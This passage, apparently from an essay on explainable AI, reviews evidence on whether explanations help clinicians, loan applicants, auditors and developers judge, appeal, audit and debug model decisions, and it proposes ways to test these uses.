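Some evidence also suggests that explanations help people judge advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, although clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations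 were wrong. A hospital might therefore use explanations to help staff decide whether to trust a system in general, but rely on other checks for each patient.

How much explanations help probably also depends on the reader's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Less experienced readers may therefore gain the most from good explanations but also be the easiest to mislead.

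One practical remedy is to give readers something they can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources it cited supported its answers. Answers with at least one supporting source were more often correct, and physicians who had been wrong on their own were more likely to correct their answers when they found such a source. Checking sources may not have caused the improvement, because easy questions may have both better sources and better answers.

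### Appeals, audits and debugging

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments test only one use. An explanation that does not improve an analyst's accuracy could still help an applicant appeal, a validator find faults in the model, or a developer fix them.

The reply is convincing for appeals. Applicants know their own income, so they can spot an error in a letter that lists "income: £0" when a loan officer might not. This works only if the letter is faithful, because applicants can't correct the record that caused the refusal if the letter cites a different one. None of the experiments above measured this benefit. Researchers could test for it by sending people refusal letters that contain one wrong figure and counting how many notice it. Regulation B also requires accurate reasons whether or not they improve anyone's decisions.

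The trial with biased models is encouraging for audits because the explanations did reveal the fault, even though clinicians reading nine cases didn't act on it. A validator who saw bone density among the main reasons in hundreds of cases of breathing trouble would have more time and a stronger reason to investigate.

Whether explanations help people debug models still needs testing. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to help people find misleading patterns a model had learned, and other work showing that many heat-map methods produce explanations that don't depend on the model they are meant to explain. A bank could test this itself by training a model with a known fault, then giving one team of validators the explanations and another team only the predictions. If the first team doesn't find the fault more often, the bank has little reason to rely on explanations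 for debugging.

None of these uses requires analysts to see an explanation while they are deciding, so a payment firm could show it only after they have recorded their own first judgment.
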